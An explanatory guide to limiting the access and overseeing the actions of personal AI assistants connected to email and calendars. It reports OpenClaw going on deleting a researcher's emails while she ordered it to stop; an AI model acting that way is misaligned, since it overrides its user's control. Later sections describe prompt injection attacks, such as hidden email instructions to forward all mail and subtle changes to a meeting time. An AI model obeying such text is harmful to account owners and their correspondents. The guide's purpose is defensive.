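# Overseeing a personal AI assistant with access to email and calendars: permissions, testing before activation and staged rollout

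## What an assistant connected to email and calendars can do, and where a person can intervene

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that reads a person's mail and calendar and can act in those accounts through software tools. It can sort and answer messages, accept invitations, move meetings and delete old threads. The ability to act is fairly new. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company's link to Microsoft 365 could only search and read until July 2026, when it gained tools to draft, send and organise email, manage calendar events and change mailbox settings. An assistant sends messages and cancels meetings in the account owner's name, and the owner bears the consequences. To oversee an assistant, a person first needs to know how a request travels from the chat window to the mail provider, and where along that route they can refuse, stop or reverse an action.

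As of December 2026, the best-known assistants of this kind come from four large companies and one open-source project. Meta's Muse runs on its own cloud computer, according to *Introducing Muse*. OpenAI's ChatGPT dots work with mail and calendars from Google, Microsoft and iCloud (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Anthropic's Claude Duet has been a research preview since October 21 (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Google launched Gemini Spark in May and renamed it Tasks in October, as Steele reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (2026). In November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that it was now free in six countries. OpenClaw is open-source software that people install and run themselves, so whoever sets it up is responsible for much of the safeguarding.

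### One request, from the user's words to the provider

A hypothetical consultant has one mailbox and two calendars, one for clients and one for family. About 120 messages arrive each day, and the assistant proposes about 40 actions (replies, acceptances and things to archive). These figures are invented to illustrate the workload and errors involved. Over 250 working days, they come to 30,000 messages and 10,000 actions, so an assistant that got 99% of its actions right would still get about two wrong every week.

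On Tuesday the consultant types "move Thursday's meeting and tell everyone". The sentence goes to the model, the part of the assistant that takes in text and produces text. Along with it the model receives the maker's general instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools, each with a short description. The model cannot open a calendar. It can only write a tool call, which is one request to an outside service in a fixed format, roughly like this:

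```
update_event(calendar="clients", event="Budget review",
             start="Friday 10:00", notify_guests=true)
```

Ordinary program code around the model extracts the tool call from the model's output and passes it to a connector, the software that links the assistant to an account and gives it a set of tools. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to an assistant and receiving tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin*, a ChatGPT plugin can include an MCP server. One firm's assistant can therefore use another firm's connector, in which case the consultant must trust both.

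The connector rewrites the call in the format that the provider, such as Google or Microsoft, requires. It also attaches an access token, a credential that lets it use the account without the password. The provider issued the token when the consultant first connected the account, and tied it to certain scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". When the call arrives, the provider's servers check that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request. They don't check whether the consultant asked for the action, so they can accept a mistaken call.

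The result comes back through the connector as more text, the model writes the next call, and the loop goes round until the model produces a final answer. The consultant's six words might turn into five calls:

| Tool call | Effect on the account | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| List Thursday's events on both calendars | None, reads only | Nobody |
| Look up when the guests are free on Friday | None, reads only | Nobody |
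| Move the event to Friday at 10:00 | Changes the calendar | Every guest, if the provider sends updated invitations |
| Search the mailbox for the thread about the meeting | None, reads only | Nobody |
| Send a message to the people in that thread | Sends mail | Every recipient |

The user didn't specify the new time or name the guests. If both calendars have a meeting on Thursday, the model has to pick one. "Everyone" could mean the four people on the invitation or the eleven on the email thread. The search for the thread may also turn up messages about a fee dispute with one of the guests, which has no bearing on the new time. Opening them would be overreach, which means taking an action or reading data beyond the task the user gave.

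Anthropic says that Duet never directly sees the user's passwords or sign-in tokens, and Meta makes a similar promise about Muse. This helps because a model cannot leak a credential that never enters its text. But it does little to limit what the assistant can do in the account, because the connector attaches the token to any permitted call it receives.

An assistant can also reach the consultant's email through a browser. Muse, dots and Duet each have a browser in the cloud, and OpenAI says a dot can fill in a saved login with the user's approval. Once an assistant is signed in to the consultant's webmail, it can click on anything the consultant could, because the scopes on the connector's token do not apply there.

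### Why a mailbox is unusually powerful

Most online accounts let someone who has forgotten a password request a reset link by email, and whoever opens the link chooses the new password. Many services also email one-time login codes. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, warns in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that an agent with access to someone's email can potentially reset the passwords of that person's bank and shopping accounts. His company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but anyone can check how resets work by clicking "forgot password". An assistant doesn't need permission to send mail to do this. If it can read the mailbox and use a browser, it can request a reset and open the link, unless the site demands further proof.

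A mailbox also holds what other people wrote in confidence, such as news of a client's unannounced redundancies or a colleague's diagnosis, and those people were never asked to consent to the assistant's access. Some makers check what the assistant sends. Duet has a dedicated classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, which examines each message for sensitive information. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* gives card numbers and government ID numbers as examples of what it should hold back. Those are easy to recognise by their format, but a sentence about the redundancies has no set format, and whether it may go to a given recipient depends on who already knows.

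An assistant that can send email can also speak for its user. A short reply agreeing to a price can bind the consultant, and the client cannot tell who wrote it. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting Muse, dots and Duet sort his inbox for months while rejecting every reply they drafted, partly because he wants to know what goes out in his name and what he is "signing up for". This is one technology writer's habit and not a measure of risk, but letting assistants sort mail without writing replies is a sensible limit. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, so that a user can forward it a single quote or copy it into a scheduling thread. If used this way without a connection to the mailbox, a dot would see only what people sent it, and recipients could see that a dot was writing.

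Anybody can put text into a mailbox. Most of the consultant's 120 daily messages come from other people, some of them strangers, and calendar invitations arrive the same way. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the assistant wrongly treats text in a message, invitation or page as an instruction. Bhargava's example is an email containing an instruction to forward every message to an outside address.

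### Instructions to the model and limits outside it

If the consultant types "never send anything without asking me", the model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the tool descriptions and the incoming mail. It usually follows the instruction, but not always. In a long session, the software may condense earlier text to make room and lose the instruction. A later message may seem to cancel it, or the model may act as if the consultant has already agreed.

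If the connector has no tool for sending email, or the token lacks the scope for it, the model can still write a call to send. The call will fail, whatever the model's reasons for writing it, because no later step will carry it out. Suggest-only mode extends this limit to every action, so the assistant can propose actions but has no technical means of taking them. Activation is when the assistant first gets the power to act in a real account.

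How well a limit outside the model protects an account depends on where it is enforced. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's app permissions determine when the assistant may read from a connected account or act in it, but they do not change what the provider has granted. If a consultant blocks sending there, OpenAI's software enforces the block, but the access token may still allow sending. The block therefore holds only as long as that software works and nobody else obtains the token. If the consultant instead withholds the scope for sending at Google or Microsoft, the token cannot be used to send email.

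Product descriptions do not always make clear which kind of control a buyer is getting. According to an OpenAI statement in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, dots doing background research that nobody asked for are limited to read-only tools, which cannot send messages or change content. OpenAI describes the control on sending mail less precisely, as safety checks that "help dots follow your instructions", for example by drafting an email and waiting for approval. That phrase could describe either a hard block on sending or a model that is merely good at complying.

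Several products add automated review, in which a model decides whether an action may run or must go to the user. Meta runs a second agent, the Sentinel, on the same machine as Muse but isolated from it, and the Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Anthropic uses a classifier to approve Duet's actions. Automated review can catch a bad action even when the assistant has ignored its instructions, but the reviewing model can misjudge. Withholding a permission scope, by contrast, blocks an action without relying on a model's judgement.

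### Five points at which a person can intervene

A person can intervene in how the assistant handles the consultant's Thursday request by choosing what access to grant, setting rules, deciding whether to approve an action, stopping the run, and reviewing or undoing the result.

Users grant access on the provider's own authorisation page, before the assistant has read or changed anything. How finely they can choose depends on the product. Muse users decide whether it can only read their mail or also send it. Someone connecting Google apps to ChatGPT can select fewer apps, but must approve every permission ChatGPT requests for the ones selected, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. In a company, administrators make part of this decision. Anthropic's tools for changing Microsoft 365 accounts stay off until one administrator consents on Microsoft's side and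 another switches them on for the organisation. The consultant can refuse access, but an assistant that sees neither email nor calendars has little to offer them. Duet, for example, needs a connection to such apps to know what is going on, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

A standing rule sets in advance whether an assistant may take a type of action freely, must ask first or may never take it. ChatGPT users can write such rules for their dots, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Makers also set some rules themselves. The Indian Express reports that Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. Standing rules cover most of the daily workload. If 25 of the consultant's 40 proposed actions are archiving and labelling,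 and the consultant allows those, only 15 are left to review.

The control for those 15 is the approval gate, which sits outside the model and holds a tool call until a person allows or denies it. Makers differ in which actions they promise to hold. Duet shows the user what it is about to do and waits before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, according to People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India*. Meta lists sending an email and making a purchase as actions that need approval. Google's Tasks pauses for "more sensitive actions", including purchases, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. None of these lists mentions moving a calendar event. So in the Thursday request, the updated invitation might go out while the email telling the guests the same thing is still waiting for the consultant's approval.

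Typing "stop" may not halt a run, because it only gives the model another instruction, which the model may not follow. In early 2026, OpenClaw kept deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, while she typed orders to stop. Users of Tasks can add instructions during a task, which helps with steering but has the same weakness. A stop control is a way to halt the assistant even if it doesn't follow instructions. One example is withdrawing the connector's access at Google or Microsoft, after which the provider refuses further calls. This doesn't block access through a browser that is still signed in or recall emails that have already been sent.

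Review comes last and depends on a record of what the assistant did. Meta says Muse shows a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and OpenAI lets users look through a dot's recent results. The consultant can then see that the assistant moved the wrong meeting and move it back, though the guests will get a second round of notices. An audit trail is much less useful for finding what the assistant failed to do. If a summary leaves out one of the consultant's 120 messages, there is no tool call to approve, stop or undo. The consultant will find the message by opening the inbox, or learn of it when the sender calls about the missing reply. Siegler at first kept checking his inbox alongside the assistants' summaries, but after a few months he grew comfortable handing over control.

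## Choose the narrowest access to the mailbox and calendar

The consultant can limit an assistant most effectively when connecting it, by withholding the scopes it does not need. Choosing scopes takes some care because Google and Microsoft divide their permissions differently, some scope names are misleading, and a few harmless tasks require scopes that also grant serious powers.

### From the consent screen to the token

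Google and Microsoft both grant access through OAuth, an open standard that lets one service use an account at another without learning the password. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The consultant clicks "connect" in the assistant's app and signs in on the provider's own site. A consent screen then lists the permissions, called scopes, that the app is requesting. If the consultant agrees, the provider issues the connector an access token for those scopes.

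Access tokens expire quickly, which limits the harm if somebody steals one. So that the user doesn't have to sign in again each time one expires, the connector usually gets a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Microsoft issues one when an app requests the `offline_access` permission, which lets the app keep working "even when users are not currently using the app". The permission doesn't give the app access to more data, but it allows an assistant to work overnight. According to OpenAI, for example, some ChatGPT users can set up tasks that respond to each new Gmail message.

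The consultant can end the assistant's access by revoking it in the provider's account settings or by disconnecting the app in the assistant. Neither step undoes what the assistant has already done, so a mail filter it created keeps running. OpenAI also warns that disconnecting a Google app does not delete the chats and saved memories that drew on it.

An app can request all its scopes at the start or request each one when a task first needs it. According to Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions*, users of Google's assistant for businesses authorise each service separately, and someone who has never used the assistant with Gmail gets the request while sending a first email. Asking then makes the reason for the request obvious, and a user who never sends email through the assistant never grants the permission.

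### The narrowest scope for each job

The table matches common jobs to scopes. These come from Google's lists for Gmail and Calendar and from the permissions reference for Microsoft Graph, the interface that outside software uses to access Microsoft 365.

| Job | Google scope | What else it permits | Microsoft scope | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort mail by sender and subject | `gmail.metadata` | Seeing the headers of every message, but no message text | `Mail.ReadBasic` | Seeing basic details of every message, but no text or attachments |
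| Summarise mail | `gmail.readonly` | Reading every message and the mail settings | `Mail.Read` | Reading every message |
| Save drafts in the mailbox | `gmail.compose` | **Sending email** | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Reading, changing and deleting any message, but not sending |
| Label or archive messages | `gmail.modify` | Reading all mail, **sending**, moving mail to the trash | `Mail.ReadWrite` | As above |
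| Send email | `gmail.send` | Writing anything to anyone, but no reading | `Mail.Send` | Writing anything to anyone, but no reading |
| Delete messages | `gmail.modify` for the trash, full mailbox access for permanent deletion | Reading and sending | `Mail.ReadWrite` | As above |
| Find free time | `calendar.freebusy` | Nothing beyond free and busy times | `Calendars.ReadBasic` | Seeing events, except for details such as their text and attachments |
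| Create, move or cancel events | `calendar.events.owned` | Doing so on every calendar the user owns, and inviting anyone | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | Doing so on all the user's calendars, and inviting anyone |

Permission names can be misleading. `gmail.labels` lets an assistant create, rename and delete labels, according to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, but the assistant needs `gmail.modify` to put a label on a message.

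Connector vendors publish their own tables, which sometimes list more access than a job needs. Nylas, which sells email and calendar connections to developers, lists `calendar.readonly` for checking free and busy times, although that scope gives access to the full details of every event. A narrower connection works in practice, as the scheduling service Cronofy shows with a free/busy option that requests only the list of the user's calendars and their availability.

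Permission to edit calendar events also lets the assistant send text to other people. When Google's business assistant creates an event, it emails the invited guests, and the event description can contain anything a message can. So if a consultant withholds every mail scope but allows event editing, the assistant can still write to strangers.

### Drafting without sending

Many people would like an assistant that writes replies and leaves them in the drafts folder. On Gmail, the scope for this is `gmail.compose`, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails". A developer could easily miss that it includes sending. Knit's *Gmail Scopes*, documentation from another connector vendor, says only that the scope lets an app create and open drafts. An assistant connected this way has a token that permits sending, even if it has no tool for doing so.

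Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an app create drafts, but Microsoft states that it does "not include permission to send mail", which requires `Mail.Send`. The Outlook connector documented in Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* requests `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, so the user has to open Outlook and send each draft.

`Mail.ReadWrite`, which an assistant needs to write drafts, also lets it read and delete everything in the mailbox. A developer, poiuytrez, asked for a narrower permission in *Mail.Write permission granularity* (2021), but Microsoft's current list still has none just for writing drafts. Until December 31, 2026, `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets an app change the subject, text and recipients of messages the user has already received, so a faulty assistant could alter the fee in a client's email. From that date, apps that do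 this will need a separate, administrator-approved permission, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026).

The scopes a connector needs also depend on how its makers built it. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, a developer named Dishant reports that a Nylas connector with `Mail.Send` could not send email until he added `Mail.ReadWrite`, and asks whether the connector saves a draft first. According to Microsoft's reference, `Mail.Send` is enough to send a message and keep a copy. A buyer who finds an extra scope on the consent screen can ask the vendor which operation needs it.

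A Gmail user who wants Google itself to block the assistant from sending email can grant only `gmail.readonly` and have the assistant write its replies in the chat window. Copying each reply into Gmail takes a few seconds.

### What ChatGPT requests and what an administrator can narrow

ChatGPT's standard connections request much more access than it needs to summarize an inbox. For Google accounts, it requests `gmail.modify`, `calendar.events` and read-only access to contacts, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). Since August, users on paid plans can connect several Google accounts, which gives ChatGPT the same access to each account.

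For Microsoft accounts, OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 permissions for mail and 11 for the calendar. The mail list includes both `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send`, so a user who accepts it loses Microsoft's separation between editing mail and sending it. It also includes permissions to change mailbox settings, edit contacts, and read and send mail from mailboxes that others have shared with the user.

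In a company, administrators can narrow this access. OpenAI says ChatGPT requests only the Google scopes that its enabled actions need, and a Google Workspace administrator decides which of those scopes to approve. To withhold a scope, the company must also disable every ChatGPT action that depends on it, or users will get errors. This works well for separating reading from writing, but it cannot separate labelling from sending, because labelling requires `gmail.modify`, which also permits sending. Administrators who keep labelling and disable only ChatGPT's send action are relying on OpenAI's software to block sending.

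For Microsoft apps, administrators can switch off optional permissions before making the request. They can remove a required permission only by disabling every action that uses it, including actions in other Microsoft apps covered by the same request. The final screen in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing identities and access, has no checkboxes, so the administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. Some Enterprise customers can also hide messages with chosen sensitivity labels, along with their attachments, from ChatGPT's searches, reads and actions, which no permission scope can do.

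### Limits that only the connector can enforce

An OAuth scope can allow an assistant to send email, but it can't limit the assistant to sending one specific email to four specific people. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes scopes as covering the operator (the type of operation) but not the operands (its particulars).

The personal blog post *Google Workspace API access* (2025) points out that in most cases scopes also cannot limit an app to one calendar. It adds that colleagues in a Google Workspace organisation can see each other's main calendars by default, so an app with `calendar.events.readonly` can read those too. Google's `calendar.events.owned.readonly` excludes colleagues' calendars because it covers only calendars the user owns, but it would still give the app access to both of the consultant's calendars if one account owns them.

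The connector has to supply whatever the provider's scopes leave out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which to apply least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. For the consultant's request to move Thursday's meeting and tell everyone, they would work like this:

- **Tools:** the connector offers no tool for deleting mail, since the task doesn't need one.
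- **Single calls:** it refuses to send anything while the assistant is still looking for a free slot.
- **Arguments:** it accepts only the client calendar, and only recipients who are on the invitation.
- **Returned data:** a search for the thread brings back the few messages about this meeting and leaves out the fee dispute.
- **Delegation:** if the assistant hands the calendar search to a second agent, that agent gets no access to mail.

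Developers often choose which tools an assistant can use but set no further limits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) finds that common agent frameworks, by default, treat making a tool available as authorising every use of it. A connector that offers `send_message` without further checks will accept any recipient the model writes.

PAuth, the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth*, derives the permitted operations from the user's sentence. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call, on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks, and in an OpenClaw installation. *Authorization Architectures* cautions that such derivations can be ambiguous. In the consultant's sentence, for example, no permission system can tell who "everyone" is without asking.

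### Computing the smallest set of permissions

A person can choose scopes by hand for the eight jobs in the table. For requests that combine several services, Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope, a program that sits between the assistant and the connected accounts and computes the smallest set of permissions each request needs.

MiniScope starts from the providers' documentation, which states the scopes that permit each method, meaning a single operation such as "list events". If one scope permits everything another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader. The assistant then submits its plan as a list of calls. Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a poor result, because many methods have several alternative scopes. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose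 variables must be whole numbers:

```
x(s) = 1 if the user grants scope s, otherwise 0

minimise    the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes
so that     at least one granted scope permits each planned call
```

The solver compares scopes by the number of methods they permit. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope P permits 3 methods, including the one for the first call. Scope Q permits 4, including the one for the second call, and scope R permits 6, including both. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives P and Q, whose counts add up to 7, while the solver picks R, whose count is 6.

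If the plan needs a scope that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it once, for the session, always or not at all. MiniScope doesn't share the real credentials with the assistant. Instead, it provides a session token that works only through MiniScope. It checks that the granted scopes cover each call before forwarding it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on model-written requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Outlook. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. When language models were given the same job, proprietary models from 2025 found the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The researchers also examined commercial connectors. ChatGPT's Gmail connection had permission for 50 methods, but its advertised tools needed only 32. Its Google Calendar connection had permission for 12 and needed 5. Claude's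 Gmail and Calendar connections requested no extra permissions. These figures describe the connectors of 2025, and OpenAI has since added tools that write. They still show that a product advertised as read-only could hold a token that allowed it to change and delete mail.

For email, MiniScope is limited by the breadth of the scopes it relies on. If the consultant always allows `gmail.modify` so that the assistant can archive newsletters, the assistant can later send a message without triggering a confirmation, because the same scope covers sending. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope does not stop harmful calls within the granted permissions. They suggest checking individual methods and arguments as an extension, but left this out to avoid overwhelming users with questions. Even with scope-level questions, 18–60% of requests in a simulation of three months of Gmail use required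 confirmation, depending on the user's habits. The simulation involved no real people, so it cannot show how carefully anyone would answer.

The result also depends on accurate documentation. Zhu and colleagues concluded that `Mail.ReadWrite` does not contain `Mail.Read`, but Thomas Mechelke, who works on Exchange at Microsoft, says it includes everything `Mail.Read` can do.

Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones, at least two minimal grants were sufficient, each permitting something the other did not. For example, to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an app can use a scope that permits 286 methods, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that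 permits 565 methods across 27 services. MiniScope would choose the first because it permits fewer methods, even though some of them change data. Counting methods also works badly for mailboxes, because sending is a single method but can do more damage than many kinds of reading.

Because Xu's tasks come from tables rather than real use, the percentages don't measure how often a mail assistant meets this problem. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right, since the choice depends on which harm that person fears more. Newer models seem to avoid plainly excessive grants. Six of them picked a minimal grant in 99% of 1,708 choices, though choosing from a list is easier than working out the scopes from documentation, which the 2025 models had to do.

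In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems, including MiniScope. They found that none fully met all three of their criteria: little effort from users, formally defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement.

### The user's own account, a delegated mailbox or a separate account

A scope sets the kinds of action a token permits, but the account the token belongs to determines which messages and calendars it can reach. The consultant can therefore use the account to restrict access in ways that scopes cannot.

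Connecting the consultant's own account takes the least work and gives the assistant the most context. It also lets the assistant access everything in the account, including password-reset links, and any email the assistant sends goes out under the consultant's name.

With delegation, the assistant has its own account, and the consultant gives that account rights to a particular mailbox or calendar. The consultant could share the client calendar for editing and keep the family calendar private. Calendar scopes alone cannot restrict access this way. Delegating the whole mailbox limits access much less, because the assistant can still read all of it. ChatGPT supports delegated Outlook mailboxes, but OpenAI says it cannot retrieve their attachments and that the request must include the exact mailbox address. Microsoft's mailbox settings determine whether recipients see a message as sent by the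 owner or on the owner's behalf.

Mailbox sharing can also widen the assistant's access by accident. If a colleague has shared a mailbox with the consultant, connecting the consultant's account with Microsoft's `.Shared` permissions gives the assistant access to the colleague's mail too.

A separate account with its own address, like the one OpenAI plans for each dot, gives the strongest separation if it has no access to the consultant's mailbox. The assistant then can't open a reset link sent to the consultant, but it also can't search old threads or notice an urgent message that nobody forwarded. Forwarding everything automatically would solve this but remove the benefit of separation, because the new account would soon hold a copy of the mailbox.

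For scheduling, a separate account with a shared client calendar seems best, because the assistant needs very little mail to find a time. Summarising 120 messages a day requires access to the real mailbox, where read-only scopes have to limit what the assistant can do.

### Reading other people's mail

Google's classification suggests that read-only access to a mailbox is riskier than it sounds. Google places `gmail.readonly` in its "restricted" category, alongside full control of the mailbox, and requires a security assessment of apps that store restricted data on their servers. `gmail.send` falls into the less strict "sensitive" category.

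Caution is warranted partly because mailboxes receive credentials. The assistant Instinct, for example, has read a login code from a user's inbox. Reading also creates copies, since text from a message goes to the model, may appear in its answer and then stays in the chat history. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT's memory is on, information from connected Google apps may also shape later conversations. The company does not train its general models directly on data from those apps, except for conversations submitted as feedback, text that users paste or upload, and anything included in ChatGPT's response. OpenAI may therefore train on a client's sentence quoted in a summary, unless the user has turned off the setting that lets it use conversations for training.

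The client whose emails are in the mailbox never saw a consent screen. Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies, the consultant may process only the personal data necessary for the purpose, and generally has to tell people who receives their data. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, which could cover the family calendar but not client mail. A confidentiality clause in a client's contract may be stricter and rule out using an outside AI service.

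Whatever the law requires, the consultant should tell clients about the assistant before their mail reaches it, for example in the engagement letter, and give them another way to send confidential material. This should be a mailbox that the assistant isn't connected to, because a read scope covers old messages as well as new ones. Turning off memory and deleting chats that contain client mail reduces the number of copies. OpenAI says it normally schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days.

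### The consultant's choice

If the consultant uses Google, `gmail.readonly` is a sensible first permission for mail, with suggested replies staying in the chat window. The assistant then can't carry out the 25 archiving and labelling actions it proposes each day. These are the least dangerous part of its work, but they require `gmail.modify`, which would also allow it to send email. Ordinary Gmail filters can archive newsletters and receipts without an assistant.

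The consultant can move the family calendar to a private Google account and share only its busy times with the work account. The connector starts with `calendar.events.freebusy`, which shows availability on every calendar the work account can see. The assistant can see that Friday at 10:00 is taken, but not that the consultant has a hospital appointment. When the consultant is ready to let the assistant move meetings, they can add `calendar.events.owned`, which lets it edit the client calendar but not the family calendar. The connector must still restrict whom the assistant can invite.

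On Microsoft 365, the consultant can let the assistant do more without raising the risk of unwanted email. `Mail.ReadWrite` without `Mail.Send` covers the summaries, the drafts and all 25 archiving and labelling actions, while Microsoft blocks sending. The assistant could still delete a client's message, so the connector should not include a delete tool. `Calendars.ReadBasic` is enough for finding free time, though it shows more than Google's free/busy scope.

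ChatGPT's standard connections fit neither plan because both connections request permission to send. The consultant could choose a connector with fewer scopes, or use a company workspace and disable write actions. In each case, the tests before activation should include checking which scopes the provider actually granted. Under the Google plan, the assistant responds to Thursday's request with a proposed time and a message to copy. The consultant moves the meeting, picks the recipients and sends the message.

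## Limit what instructions hidden in incoming messages can cause

Strangers can also try to use the permissions that the consultant grants. When the assistant summarises the morning's mail or reads the day's events, the connector passes the model all the text that outsiders put in those messages and invitations. An outsider can include instructions to the model in that text, which is called prompt injection. If the model follows them, the assistant acts with the consultant's permissions, even if the consultant hasn't clicked on anything.

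The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, attributes the problem to the lack of clear separation between trusted instructions and outside data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two get mixed. The software marks each part of a conversation with its origin, such as the user or a tool, but then joins the parts into one string. Developers train their models to give the user's part priority, but no code enforces that priority.

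Clearer marking would not solve the whole problem, because many emails contain legitimate requests. If a client writes "please send the revised budget to Priya by Friday", the consultant may want the assistant to do it. The model can't determine from the wording whether it should, because that depends on who really wrote the message, what the consultant has delegated and whether Priya may see the budget.

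Models also have more trouble with injections that stay close to the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes. A model may ignore inserted text that tells it to abandon the announcement, yet accept text that changes the starting time from 10 to 11. The researchers tested seven models on language tasks from ten datasets and on two sets of agent tasks, with three attempts per task. Every model failed more often when the attack was meant to cause a small error or disclosure than when it was aimed at a fixed, unrelated result. On the language tasks, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded 3.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist injection, while attacks aimed at a plausible error succeeded 36.7% of the time. The consultant might therefore get a summary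 with the wrong meeting time, and no permission setting would prevent that.

### Private data, text from strangers and a way out

Stealing data takes more than a misled model. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post for the security company Sophos, takes the phrase from the developer Simon Willison. It describes an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker can make such an agent find something private and send it away. The consultant's possible setups compare as follows:

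| Setup | Private data | Text from strangers | Way to send data out | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.events.freebusy`, with replies in the chat window | Whole mailbox | Yes | None through Google | No |
| The same, plus `calendar.events.owned` | Mailbox and client calendar | Yes | Invitations to anyone | **Yes** |
| `gmail.modify` | Whole mailbox | Yes | Email to anyone | **Yes** |
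| `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Calendars.ReadBasic` | Mailbox and calendars | Yes | None until the consultant sends a draft | No |
| ChatGPT's standard Google or Microsoft connection | Mailbox and calendars | Yes | Email and invitations to anyone | **Yes** |
| Separate account with the client calendar shared | Client calendar and whatever people send to the account | Yes | Email and invitations to anyone | **Yes**, but with much less to steal |

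The second row is easy to overlook. If a consultant starts with read-only mail and later lets the assistant move meetings, the new permission completes the combination, because guests receive the event descriptions. A browser completes it in every row, since a web request can carry data to the site.

The combination allows theft, but an attacker can do other damage with only part of it. Under the Microsoft setup, a hidden instruction could make the assistant delete a client's message if the connector has a delete tool. The consultant can usually recover a deleted message. But recovery tools can't restore privacy after a leak, according to course slides from UT Austin.

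Removing any one of the three powers prevents this kind of theft, however persuasive the hidden text is. The easiest to remove is the power to send data out. The consultant does this by withholding the scopes for sending and inviting and giving the assistant no browser.

Removing text from strangers is harder. The consultant could restrict the assistant to mail from known contacts, but a contact's reply may quote a stranger, and criminals sometimes take over real accounts. Removing private data means using the separate account, where the assistant cannot summarise the main mailbox. The consultant could also split the work between two assistants, one that reads the mailbox but cannot send, and another that manages the client calendar and writes to guests but never sees the mailbox. This works as long as the consultant carries information between them by hand. If software passes the first assistant's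 summaries to the second, the combined system has all three powers again.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

Developers can keep all three powers and instead stop outside text from reaching the model that decides what to do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. A second model, the reader, processes the emails but has no tools. For "move Thursday's meeting and tell everyone", the plan might look like this:

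```
event  = find_event(calendar="clients", day="Thursday")
slot   = first_free_time(event.guests, day="Friday")
update_event(event, start=slot)
thread = search_mail(event.title)
people = reader("Who takes part in this thread?", thread)
send_message(to=people, text="New time: " + slot)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. A hidden instruction in the thread can make the reader return a wrong name, but it can't add a line to the program. To deal with the wrong name, the interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) describes a similar case, in which the reader extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted tag, so a rule can block sending anything to it.

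CaMeL therefore guarantees that the text of a message cannot add actions to the plan, and its rules can stop that text from redirecting data. But the planner has no access to the messages' contents, so it can't plan for a request like "do what Anna asks in her last email", where the right steps depend on the email.

Papers differ on how much defences like CaMeL reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the simulated attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type lose up to 30% of completed tasks on the same benchmark. It also notes that earlier comparisons were uneven, because the protected agents had to finish without help while the unprotected ones could act without asking. A developer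 should expect the larger loss on mail tasks that depend on a message's content.

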